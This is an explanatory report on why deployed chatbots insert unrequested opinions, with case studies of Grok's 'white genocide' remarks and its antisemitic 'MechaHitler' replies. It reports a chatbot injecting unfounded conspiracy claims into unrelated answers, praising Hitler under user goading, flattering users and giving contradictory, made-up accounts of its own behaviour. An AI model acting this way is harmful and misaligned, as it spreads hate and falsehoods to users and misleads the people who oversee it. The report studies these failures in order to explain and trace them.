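# Unrequested Opinions and Commentary in Deployed Chatbots: Causes, Effects on User Trust, and Company Accountability

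## What an editorial insertion is and how it gets into an answer

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most widely used chatbots run on a large language model, a system that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. People ask chatbots for recipes, letters, computer code and explanations, and mostly get what they asked for, but sometimes the answer also includes an unrequested political remark, moral verdict, compliment or sudden change of subject. In May 2025, a baseball podcast's account asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, for a shortstop's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that Grok gave the statistics and then launched into a monologue about attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

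An *editorial insertion* is an opinion, judgement or off-topic remark in a chatbot's answer that the user did not ask for and the answer did not need. Readers usually cannot tell where it came from. It may come from a written instruction by the *operator*, the company or public body that deploys the chatbot and controls its instructions, whether or not it trained the model. It may also be a habit from training that nobody at the company intended, or a sentence from a web page the software had just fetched. Who should be held accountable for the remark depends on its source.

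### The definition and some cases that strain it

A passage is an editorial insertion if the user did not ask for it, it judges something or changes the subject, and the answer would be just as accurate and safe without it. The third condition is the hardest to apply. The practical way to test it is to delete the passage and check whether the remaining answer is less accurate or more likely to harm someone who acts on it.

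OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave and includes sample answers marked as compliant or as violations. In one sample from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since revised, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The answer marked as a violation explains that a jirga is a tribal council, still in use, and adds that modern courts should probably replace it. That opinion is a clear example of an editorial insertion, because the user didn't ask for it and the explanation loses nothing without it.

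A user who asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache may get a dose and a warning about the daily maximum. The user did not ask for the warning, but the answer would be less safe without it, so it is not an editorial insertion. An added sentence about how readily people take pills these days would be an insertion. The definition applies to individual passages, so part of a paragraph can be an insertion while the rest is not.

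A necessary correction can also come with an editorial insertion. If a user remarks that the Earth is flat, a reply that went along with the claim would be inaccurate. The reply that OpenAI approves mentions the scientific consensus and asks why the user brings it up, while the reply it rejects opens with an apology for being unable to endorse the claim. The correction is necessary even if the user doesn't welcome it, but the apology adds a judgement of the user's belief without making the answer more accurate. Praise can be inserted at the same point. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors in a user's message, finds the responses ambiguous and ineffective. Its labelling scheme has a separate category for praise of the user's statement, with "astute" and "insightful" among the examples. Calling a mistaken statement astute is an insertion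 and a small instance of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

A slanted answer to a request for an opinion is a separate problem from an unrequested opinion. For example, a user might ask whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects an answer that argues only for adoption, because its moralising tone might alienate people with valid reasons to go to a breeder, but the user did ask for a judgement. The same is true when an operator instructs its chatbot to oppose affirmative action and a user who asks for the chatbot's view gets the operator's. OpenAI generally allows this, though it concedes that the user may not know about the instruction.

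A wrong date in a history answer is an error but not an insertion, because it is on topic and contains no judgment. *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* (Pantsar and Fabry, 2024) traces such errors to the fact that chatbots work by detecting probabilistic patterns in their training data. An off-topic remark that is also false is both an error and an insertion.

Whether a paid recommendation is an editorial insertion depends on what the user asked. If a user asks for a soup recipe and the answer praises one brand of stock because the brand has paid, the praise is an insertion with a commercial motive. If the user asked which stock to buy, the recommendation was wanted, and the problem is the undisclosed payment. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose that users think of chatbots as skilled salespeople whose objectives are set by the deploying organisation. They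 point to announcements that advertising may enter ChatGPT's answers, a practice that researchers have begun to test in experiments. Their own argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. The *Model Spec* forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal. In its example, a user short of money asks about a paid plan, and the approved answer says that the free one may well be enough.

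The deletion test does not always produce a clear result. When a user asks for American SAT scores broken down by ethnicity and parents' education, OpenAI's approved answer lists the figures and ends with a note that a complex interplay of factors, including socioeconomic status, influences the differences. The figures would still be true without the note. But people disagree about whether readers would then draw a false conclusion from them, so they will also disagree about whether the note is an insertion.

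OpenAI also wants its chatbot to make some insertions. In another sample, a user who has previously said that saving for a house comes first asks for a resignation letter for the next day. OpenAI wants the chatbot to mention the house before writing anything, and counts writing a competent letter right away as a violation. Mentioning the house meets all three conditions for an insertion, unless "safe" is read broadly enough to include protecting the user's savings. The term describes only how a remark relates to the request, so an insertion can be a good idea or a bad one.

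### From training to answer

Developers build a language model by feeding it an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, the *weights*, until it predicts well which *token* (a word or piece of a word) comes next. After this general training, the model can continue almost any text in the manner of similar texts. If people who write about a subject usually include a complaint, a complaint becomes a likely continuation of text about that subject.

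*Post-training* comes afterwards and shapes the model's manner, values and helpfulness. One technique is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train the model to imitate chosen example answers, some of them written by earlier models. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a *reward signal* scores the model's answers and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Both techniques are imprecise. For example, if raters prefer answers with some personality, the reward also reinforces whatever else those answers contain, including stray opinions.

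Companies write down what they want post-training to achieve. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* presents such a document for its chatbot Claude, calling it a crucial part of training but warning that Claude's outputs may not always adhere to it. OpenAI likewise says that its production models do not yet fully reflect its *Model Spec*. The intention on volunteered opinions is clear enough. The *Model Spec* bars the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously; a model that did would always have a reason to lecture users.

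The model's weights are normally fixed by the time a user opens the chatbot, and nearly everything else that shapes the answer arrives as text. The operator's software assembles the conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. In OpenAI's scheme, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a web search; assistant messages are the model's own replies. The system and developer messages together serve as what most people call the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company running a chatbot places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not be aware of these messages. It may also insert system messages without telling outside developers who use its API, the interface through which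 their software sends text to the model.

The software can also add text to a user's message, or replace the message, before the model reads it. This *hidden added text* might be a policy reminder or a reworded version of the request.

The model then writes its reply. If it needs to look something up, it writes a request to a tool, and the software adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. By default, OpenAI gives tool results no authority, so the model should not obey a command it finds on a web page, although the October 2025 revision allows some exceptions where they fit the user's intent. But the page's text is still part of the model's input, and opinions in it can influence the reply even if no one has given an instruction. The software may then add a notice, not written by the model, below the finished reply.

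An insertion can therefore enter in six places: general training data, post-training, the system prompt, hidden added text, retrieved posts or web pages, and notices that the software appends afterwards. For *Golden Gate Claude*, a 24-hour demonstration in May 2024, Anthropic researchers instead strengthened the pattern of activity inside the model that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought the bridge into most of its answers. Asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across and paying the toll. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a later project, tried the same kind of steering on an open model with the Eiffel Tower and found that a simple instruction in the system prompt still worked better. Internal steering and a system prompt can thus give a model the same fixation, which makes it harder to trace an answer back to its cause.

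### One sentence, six origins

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a lentil soup recipe that serves four. The chatbot lists the ingredients, explains the method, and ends with "Lentils are a sensible choice now that the government has let food prices run wild."

The remark about prices could come from the general training data alone. Food writers complain about prices, often after the word "cheap", and the model sometimes reproduces the pattern. Or raters in post-training may have preferred answers that sounded topical and a little opinionated, and the reward signal spread that style to subjects where it didn't belong. The operator may have written a line in the system prompt asking the model to mention the cost of living whenever food comes up. The software may instead attach a note about prices, as hidden text, to every message containing a recipe. The chatbot may also have searched the web,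 found a cook's blog, and repeated the blogger's political views along with the recipe. Or the model may have written only the recipe, and the software added a campaign message below it.

Users can't tell from the tone or politics of an inserted remark how it got into the answer. When a remark suits the owner of the company, they may suspect a deliberate instruction, and they may be right, but training on text that leans the same way would also produce it.

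### Evidence that separates the causes

The pattern across time, products and versions does differ by cause. The table shows the pattern we would expect for the soup remark if each cause acted alone.

| Route | Onset | Where it appears | Without the system prompt | In later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training data | Present from the model's release | Every product that uses the model | Continues | Likely to recur if the data stay similar |
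| Post-training | Arrives with a new version; may grow over several | Every product that uses that version | Continues, perhaps more weakly | Recurs if developers reuse the rewards or example answers |
| System prompt | Sudden, after an edit | Products with that prompt | Stops | Depends on the prompt |
| Hidden added text | Sudden; may affect only certain messages | Products with that software | Continues until the added text goes too | Depends on the software |
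| Retrieved pages | Comes and goes with the search results | Products with search switched on | Continues until search is off | Can affect any model that reads the page |
| Appended notice | Sudden, in fixed wording | Products with that software | Continues | Independent of the model |

In real products, the speed of onset is less reliable evidence of the cause than the table suggests. A sudden onset suggests an edit to a prompt or to the software, since a company can change either within minutes, while a new round of training takes longer. But operators also swap the model in a running product. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when the company retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with newer ones. A week later, OpenAI announced that paying users who hit a usage limit would drop to a smaller model. A user could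 therefore see a new habit appear suddenly in the middle of a conversation even though nobody had edited a prompt. A slow onset is ambiguous too, because companies often release changes to a few users at a time.

Comparing products is more informative, and the same notes provide an example. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a change to the system prompt that governs the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the models in ChatGPT. On 10 February, it announced an update to the model itself, "in ChatGPT and the API". A quirk that appeared in ChatGPT but not in the API in late January would suggest that the prompt was the cause, while one that appeared in both in mid-February would suggest the model. The comparison is useful but imperfect because OpenAI may add its own system messages to API requests.

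The most direct test is an *ablation*, which removes one component, such as a single line of the prompt, to see whether the behaviour disappears. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, the tester has to repeat the same questions many times with and without the line. If the soup remark vanishes when the operator deletes the words "be candid about current affairs", then the line was necessary under those conditions, but it might have been harmless with a different model that had never learned to complain about food prices. In such a case, the cause is the combination of the line and the model, and a company that reports only the line leaves out the model's part in it.

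But if the remark persists in the next model under a newly written prompt, training is the most likely cause. Supervised fine-tuning can pass on an old model's mannerisms when its answers are used as training examples for a new one. This possibility is relevant to the goblin metaphors that ChatGPT produced in 2025 and 2026.

Outsiders can date the first complaints, compare a consumer chatbot with the API and, where an operator publishes its system prompt, run that prompt with and without the suspect line. They cannot see the edit history of a private prompt, the reward scores, or the exact hidden text added to the model's input. For those, the public depends on the *post-mortem*, the responsible company's published account of what went wrong, why, and what it changed. The company has the best view of what happened but also a stake in how it is described, so a post-mortem is more credible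 when it includes details that others can check.

### Why the chatbot's own account is weak evidence

When a chatbot makes a strange remark, users often ask it why, and journalists quote its replies. Grok, for example, gave contradictory explanations for its remarks about South Africa.

A chatbot's explanation of a remark comes from the same process as the remark itself. The model predicts what a plausible explanation would look like given the conversation so far, and an accusing question already contains much of the answer. One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You in Three Simple Steps* warns that asking a chatbot how it chose a joke or a recommendation will produce a convincing explanation and, in effect, guarantee a lie. "Lie" is too strong if it implies intent, but the practical advice is sound, because a model has no record of its own training to look up. If a user asks whether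 a reward signal taught it to talk about food prices, it can only compose a plausible answer.

Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) notes that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time, even with identical prompts. A screenshot shows only one of these answers, usually the most striking. A confident tone doesn't help readers judge an answer either. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports on a study suggesting that language models may misjudge their own confidence, although an admission of low confidence is a good sign that the answer shouldn't be trusted. The study concerns answers in general, so it supports the point about self-explanation only indirectly.

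Asking the model about its system prompt works a little better, because the prompt is in the model's input and the model can sometimes repeat it. But OpenAI wants the model to keep the wording of system and developer messages private by default, and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. The model should ordinarily refuse to answer rather than lie, and it may never lie to protect an instruction that is only implicitly confidential. If the operator has explicitly marked an instruction as confidential, the model may falsely deny it as a last resort. In OpenAI's example, a strictly confidential instruction bans the word "delve". The user asks whether the model has recently seen the opening words of that instruction and demands a yes or a no, and the approved answer is "NO". A denial therefore doesn't show that there is no such instruction. A confession is weak evidence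 too, because a user who insists that there is a secret order has already told the model what to confess.

Some insertions happen in ways the model can't detect. Hidden text added by the company may reach the model as part of the user's message, so the model treats it as the user's words. The software may also add a notice after the reply, which the model may never receive.

A chatbot's account is still useful as a lead. If several people extract the same long passage word for word in separate, fresh conversations, without suggesting the wording, the chatbot is unlikely to have invented it. Testers can then remove the passage, or the operator can be asked to confirm it.

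## Grok brings up South Africa, May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X added remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to replies about baseball, pets and television. xAI blamed an edit to the account's prompt. It did not publish the edited text, so outsiders have had to rely on the replies, most of which soon disappeared from X.

### The genocide claim

People who speak of "white genocide" allege a plot to exterminate white people. In the South African version, the supposed victims are mainly white farmers. The claim has long circulated on the far right, and Musk, who was born in South Africa, has promoted it on X.

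Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, call the allegations unfounded. They cite police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the motive is theft in the vast majority of cases. They also cite a 2018 analysis by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American civil-rights organisation, which found that white South Africans, roughly 9% of the population, are underrepresented among murder victims. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reports that a South African court found the claims of genocide untrue in February 2025.

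The Atlantic's *The Day Grok Told Everyone About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports that racially motivated killings of white farmers have occurred but are not a disproportionate share of murders in South Africa, which has a great deal of violent crime. PinkNews' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot loses it* (2025) reports that the country's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, has called the idea that white people are persecuted there a "completely false narrative". Because his government is the one accused, his denial is weaker evidence than the court's finding and the crime figures.

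The subject was already in the news that week. On Monday, 12 May, the first white South Africans to receive refugee status from the Trump administration landed in the United States.

### From the edit to xAI's statement

On Tuesday, Musk shared a post about a South African road lined with white crosses, each supposedly representing a murdered white farmer. X users asked Grok whether this was true, and it replied that the crosses honoured farmers of every race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* describes this exchange alongside what happened the next morning.

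xAI dates the edit to "approximately 3:15 AM PST" on Wednesday. California was on daylight time in May, so the company presumably meant 3:15 a.m. by local clocks, or 6:15 a.m. on the East Coast. One report conflicts with this. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Short-Circuits With ‘White Genocide’ Rants* has the remarks starting on Tuesday, though it quotes no reply with a time attached. Axios mentions screenshots from "the past few days" that it could not immediately verify. A single authentic reply from Tuesday would mean that xAI's account was wrong about the time or left out an earlier cause.

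Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at *The New York Times*, brought the replies to wide attention. Hip-Hop Wired links to his post, and the post's ID indicates that it went up at about 1:29 p.m. Eastern. If xAI's time for the edit is right, the edit had been live for more than seven hours by then.

Other people began testing Grok that afternoon. A reporter tagged it under a video of a cat in a sink and asked "is this true". Grok replied about South African farm murders and did not mention the cat; Peters quotes the full reply in *Grok really wanted people to know that claims of white genocide*. Grok responded the same way to a photograph of a puppy. When asked how many times HBO had changed its name, it answered and then turned to South Africa without any transition. A user asked it to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game *Fortnite*. Grok did so, then added a passage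 on "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers.

CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025) reports that its journalists reproduced the behaviour from several X accounts. This is stronger evidence than screenshots, which are easy to fake, and it makes it unlikely that one user's history was responsible. According to The Daily Beast, NBC News found more than 20 such replies to unrelated questions. But Grok did not bring up South Africa every time. In the test described in Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About ‘White Genocide’*, it correctly explained a well-known joke about spending $3,600 on candles and answered a question about a *Time* article normally.

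The remarks stopped on Wednesday afternoon, according to The Atlantic, and most of them disappeared from X. Gizmodo noted at 6:45 p.m. Eastern that the reply about the puppy was gone. Gizmodo assumed that X had removed the replies, while AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) describes Grok deleting its own. Because of the deletions, nobody outside the company can count the unrelated replies or establish when the first one appeared.

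xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day and then posted a statement on Thursday night. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) carries a time stamp equivalent to 9:50 p.m. on Thursday in California, so the explanation came less than 43 hours after the edit.

### How one instruction reached unrelated answers

X users can ask Grok a question by tagging it in a reply to someone's post. The model's input includes the post, the question and the account's standing prompt, and the model can also draw on other posts from X. An instruction about South African politics in the standing prompt is therefore part of the input even when the question is unrelated, such as one about a cat.

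Models usually ignore instructions that are irrelevant to the question, but they have no separate step that first decides whether an instruction applies. "Is this true?" under a picture of a cat gives the model no claim to check, while the political instruction does. The same question accompanied the puppy and a photograph from a dog show. In a deleted post that User Mag quotes, Grok linked the habit to "is this true", though its explanation is weak evidence. The candle joke came with the same question but got a normal answer, perhaps because the post contained a claim that many people had already discussed. Vague questions can't be the whole explanation, since the questions about HBO and the shortstop were clear.

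Experts who commented before xAI's statement mostly suspected the prompt. Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that someone was probably placing a block of text about South Africa in front of whatever users sent. He argued that a subtler change to the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt, but said that fine-tuning could have gone wrong and made the model apply a newly learned pattern everywhere, or that xAI could have strengthened the concept inside the model, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. The sudden start and quick fix favour Guzdial's explanation, and xAI later confirmed that the change was to a prompt.

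Jen Golbeck, a University of Maryland computer scientist who had posted the dog-show photograph, told Cheddar that someone had "hard-coded" the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. Her evidence was that chatbot output normally varies a lot, while these replies kept making nearly identical points. That is good evidence for a shared source text, but "hard-coded" is too strong, because a fixed message would not have varied in wording and even in its verdict, as these replies did. Grok called the genocide claim a myth in its reply about the cat, but advised "distrust in mainstream denials of targeted violence" in one about a landscape photograph.

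Some replies also suggest where the text was inserted. When a user asked who was sitting next to the actor Timothée Chalamet at a basketball game, Grok's reply included the false statement that "the post discusses South African politics". The reply about the shortstop mentioned "the South African context" as though it had come up in the podcast. In both cases the model seems to have treated the added text as part of the conversation. This is at least as consistent with hidden text attached to each user's message as with a line in the system prompt. xAI's phrase, "the Grok response bot's prompt", could refer to either.

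### What xAI confirmed and what it left out

In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, xAI gave the time of the edit but not of its reversal. It called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", but did not name the topic. xAI also said that the edit violated its policies and values, and that whoever made it had bypassed the existing review process for prompt changes.

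The wording of the altered prompt remains unknown, although Grok showed the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci a passage that it presented as the prompt. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the instructions reportedly called for broad scepticism of "mainstream narratives". The surviving replies are consistent with that. Grok professed scepticism of "both sides" in its reply about the puppy and of "both narratives" in its reply about HBO, although neither question involved a dispute. But Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, which also reported the exchange with Tufekci, warned readers not to trust Grok's version. Grok could have composed a plausible prompt from its own replies and the public discussion of them.

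It is also not known who made the edit. Many people suspected Musk because the remarks matched his views and Grok had contradicted him the day before. Gizmodo noted that he was in the Middle East, where it was early afternoon at the time of the edit, but conceded that it had no proof and that employees might have acted to please him. xAI's statement implied that an employee was responsible, without explicitly saying so, by promising that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company did not disclose what happened to the people involved.

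The motive is also unclear. Whoever made the edit may have meant to change only Grok's answers about South Africa, and the unrelated replies may have been an accident. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought the unrelated replies looked like the result of "a recently applied patch". If the patch had worked as its writer presumably wanted, Grok would have slanted only its answers to people who asked about South Africa, and far fewer people would have noticed.

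### Grok's explanations of itself

Grok's explanations varied between conversations. AFP reports that when a user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to raise "white genocide". On Wednesday, it told CNBC that it "appears" to have been instructed to do so, and that Musk's influence was the likely source. On Thursday morning, it told CNBC that it "wasn't programmed to give any answers promoting or endorsing harmful ideologies". Most readers would take Thursday's answer as a denial of Wednesday's, although the two are compatible if read narrowly, since an instruction to raise a subject is not an instruction to promote an ideology.

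Other outlets reported different explanations from Grok. According to Nolan and Smith, Grok wrote to Fortune's reporters that xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the genocide narrative as real. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) reports that Grok blamed a fine-tuning update that gave too much weight to the topic's "embeddings", the numbers a model uses to represent meaning. Straight Arrow News' *Musk’s Grok giving unsolicited comments about ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* reports that it blamed a "misalignment" in the training data. After xAI published its statement, Grok's replies blamed "some rogue employee", a phrase the statement does not contain.

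The most technical of these explanations, about embeddings, contradicts xAI's own, so an explanation could be detailed and convincing without being accurate. Grok's Wednesday reply to CNBC cited X users and news reports that had described the odd replies, which suggests that Grok was repeating public speculation. A journalist who quoted Grok as confirmation would have been repeating that speculation too.

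### The February edit and the Holocaust reply

In February 2025, X users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He wrote that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved.

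As in May, xAI is the only source for who did it and why. The instruction itself is much better documented, because users could read Grok's prompt at the time and the company confirmed what they had found. Its effect was harder to notice from Grok's answers alone, because it removed sources from relevant answers and added nothing.

The Decoder argues that xAI may control Grok through more than prompts. In tests in April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggests that fine-tuning or adjusted output probabilities may explain this. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is mixed. AFP reported in May that Grok had recently named Musk as the likely "biggest disinformation spreader on X", so the criticism had not disappeared completely.

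The Holocaust reply is harder to trace. On 15 May, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed the figure of around six million to records "often cited by mainstream sources" and then cast doubt on it (Ha, 2025, *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’*). The Decoder reports that Grok also suggested the number might have been manipulated for political reasons. The user had asked for the number, so the reply was on topic, but Grok added the doubt unprompted, and it was unfounded given the extensive historical evidence for the figure.

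The Decoder considers it possible that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" produced this. The link is uncertain because outsiders don't know when the prompt was changed back. The South Africa remarks had stopped by Wednesday evening, so the altered prompt may no longer have been in use on Thursday. On 19 May, The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected.

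The most widely circulated explanation came from Grok. The Guardian quotes a reply that cites a "programming error" and an unauthorised change that made Grok question mainstream narratives. Futurism quotes another reply, which defended the original answer as "nuanced, not skeptical". Later coverage did not always distinguish Grok's account from the company's. For example, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) mentions the Holocaust reply and the South Africa remarks together, then gives xAI's "unauthorized modification" as the explanation. The company's statement of 15 May covers only the edit that directed a response on "a political topic".

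### What became of the promises

xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review "every prompt change". It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, in case automated systems missed them.

xAI acted on the first promise within a day. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a Chinese developers' guide to the files, dates their release to 16 May and lists prompts for the chat assistant, a search feature, an "explain" button on X and the reply bot. The files are templates. For example, the chat assistant's template includes a line about searching the web that is left out when search is off. Readers can therefore see the standing instructions but not the complete text the model receives with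 a particular question.

Publishing the prompts allowed some outside scrutiny, but the record soon proved incomplete. In July 2025, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic replies partly on a line that praised Grok for not being afraid to offend the politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that xAI was updating the files by hand, called the process "clearly not adequate", and recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. This weakness matters most for an incident like the one in May, because an employee who edits the live prompt without permission will not leave a public trace if someone has to copy each change to GitHub.

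xAI's collection of Grok prompts remained online into 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a directory of software projects, lists the collection as one year old and bookmarked by more than 4,100 GitHub users. Because the entry does not give the date of the latest change, it does not show that xAI keeps the files current or that they match the prompts Grok now uses.

The other two promises concern xAI's internal workings, and no one could check them from the company's statement, which did not describe the new review procedure, the size of the monitoring team or how quickly the team was supposed to act. Platformer called the team a rare investment by Musk in trust and safety, "assuming xAI actually follows through". It is not publicly known whether xAI set up the team or whether it still exists in 2026. On 8 July 2025, less than eight weeks after making the promises, xAI again removed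 an instruction from Grok's prompt.

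## Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok's account on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game character, and sneered at Jewish surnames. The same day, xAI removed an instruction that had been in Grok's published prompt for about two days and had encouraged the chatbot to make "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated". Three days later, xAI published a post-mortem that blamed a different set of instructions.

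### The days before the pause

Musk had been complaining about Grok's politics for weeks. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR notes is correct. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". He then invited X users to post things that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" as training material. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) found numerous falsehoods among the submissions, including a claim that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

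On Friday, 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The company changed the public prompt over the weekend, on Sunday according to NPR. The new version included the line about political incorrectness and an instruction to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

An early antisemitic reply came in a thread about films, described in The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*. Someone wrote that enjoying films "becomes almost impossible once you know", and a second person asked, "once I know what?" Grok answered with complaints about anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. A user then asked whether a "particular group" ran Hollywood and put such themes into films, and Grok named Jewish executives. eWeek points out that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic.

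xAI dates the change that it later blamed to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, 7 July. By mid-morning on Tuesday, users were accusing Grok of a new tilt to the right and connecting it with the weekend's prompt edit, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. The exchanges about Hitler spread across X during the day. At 3:13 p.m. Pacific, a little over 16 hours after the change, xAI disabled Grok's replies on X. NPR noticed that the account went on producing images for a while. Users could still talk to Grok in private, as Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports.

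### Provoked and unprovoked replies

Grok made its best-documented unrequested remark in reply to a neutral question. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reproduces the exchange. An X user had posted a screenshot of a TikTok video in which a woman reacted to a sexist comment about women in the military, and another user asked Grok, "Who is this lady?" Grok said she was Cindy Steinberg, a radical leftist celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." "Every damn time" is a stock antisemitic response to Jewish surnames.

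Grok also apparently misidentified the woman in the video. A troll account under the name Grok gave had called children who died in the floods "future fascists", but the account seems to have had no connection with the woman. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok as early as 2021. The user wanted a name, and an accurate answer would have been that Grok didn't know. The user hadn't asked for Grok's comments about floods and surnames.

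The Hitler reply was different because a user was trying to elicit it. After several people had asked Grok to explain the surname remark, one asked which 20th-century historical figure could best "deal with this problem". Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question", in a post that CBS News quotes. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* counts the Hitler post among those in which Grok brought up Steinberg unprompted, but the user's question invited both the subject and the answer.

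Other users were more open about what they wanted. Gizmodo's *Round Them Up* (2025) describes one who called the chatbot "GroKKK". Grok replied that if noticing patterns made it so, "then hood me up". Another asked for more examples of when "it was them", and Grok listed Jewish academics. According to NPR, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

The film thread falls between these cases. The user who asked "Once I know what?" had not requested a complaint about diversity, so Grok introduced the politics in its first answer. The follow-up about a group that ran Hollywood was a leading question, though the user left Grok to name the group.

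Engadget reports that Grok also began mentioning Steinberg in other posts without prompting. According to CBS News, Grok sometimes admitted that it had misidentified her, then brought her up again later in the same conversation. These remarks most resemble the ones Grok made about South Africa in May. Nobody outside xAI can say how common they were compared with remarks that users provoked, because the company deleted many of the posts and the surviving screenshots overrepresent the most shocking ones.

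### xAI's post-mortem

Late on Friday, 11 July, xAI apologised through Grok's account for the "horrific behavior that many experienced" and explained what it thought had happened. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes long passages of the statement, and a Dutch-language web page, *Groks instructies*, reproduces a fuller text that matches them.

xAI said that its 7 July update changed "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", presumably software that prepares the model's input. According to the company, the update unintentionally added a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones that had been retired but not yet deleted. xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model and affected no other service using Grok.

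xAI did not specify whether the software attached the instructions to the standing prompt or to each user's message, which would make them hidden added text. In either case, someone reading the published prompt on 8 July would not have known about them.

There were eleven attached instructions. Some were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post, admitting when it was guessing and never promising users any action. Others described Grok's character, which was to be "maximally based" (internet slang for saying what one thinks no matter who objects) and "extremely skeptical", without blindly deferring to "mainstream authority or media".

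xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible lines, and blamed three. The first described Grok as telling it like it is and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging", and not to repeat information already in the original post.

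According to xAI, these lines made the bot set aside its "core values" when a controversial opinion would be more engaging. They also made it reinforce leanings that users had introduced, including hate speech in the same thread, when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

This is far more informative than the statement on the South Africa remarks, in which xAI quoted none of the altered prompt. Outsiders can read the instructions and judge whether the explanation is plausible, but they cannot check the ablations. xAI did not report how many posts it tested, how often Grok produced hateful replies with all eleven instructions in place, or how far the rate fell when testers removed each line. A line might have been harmful alone or only in combination with the others.

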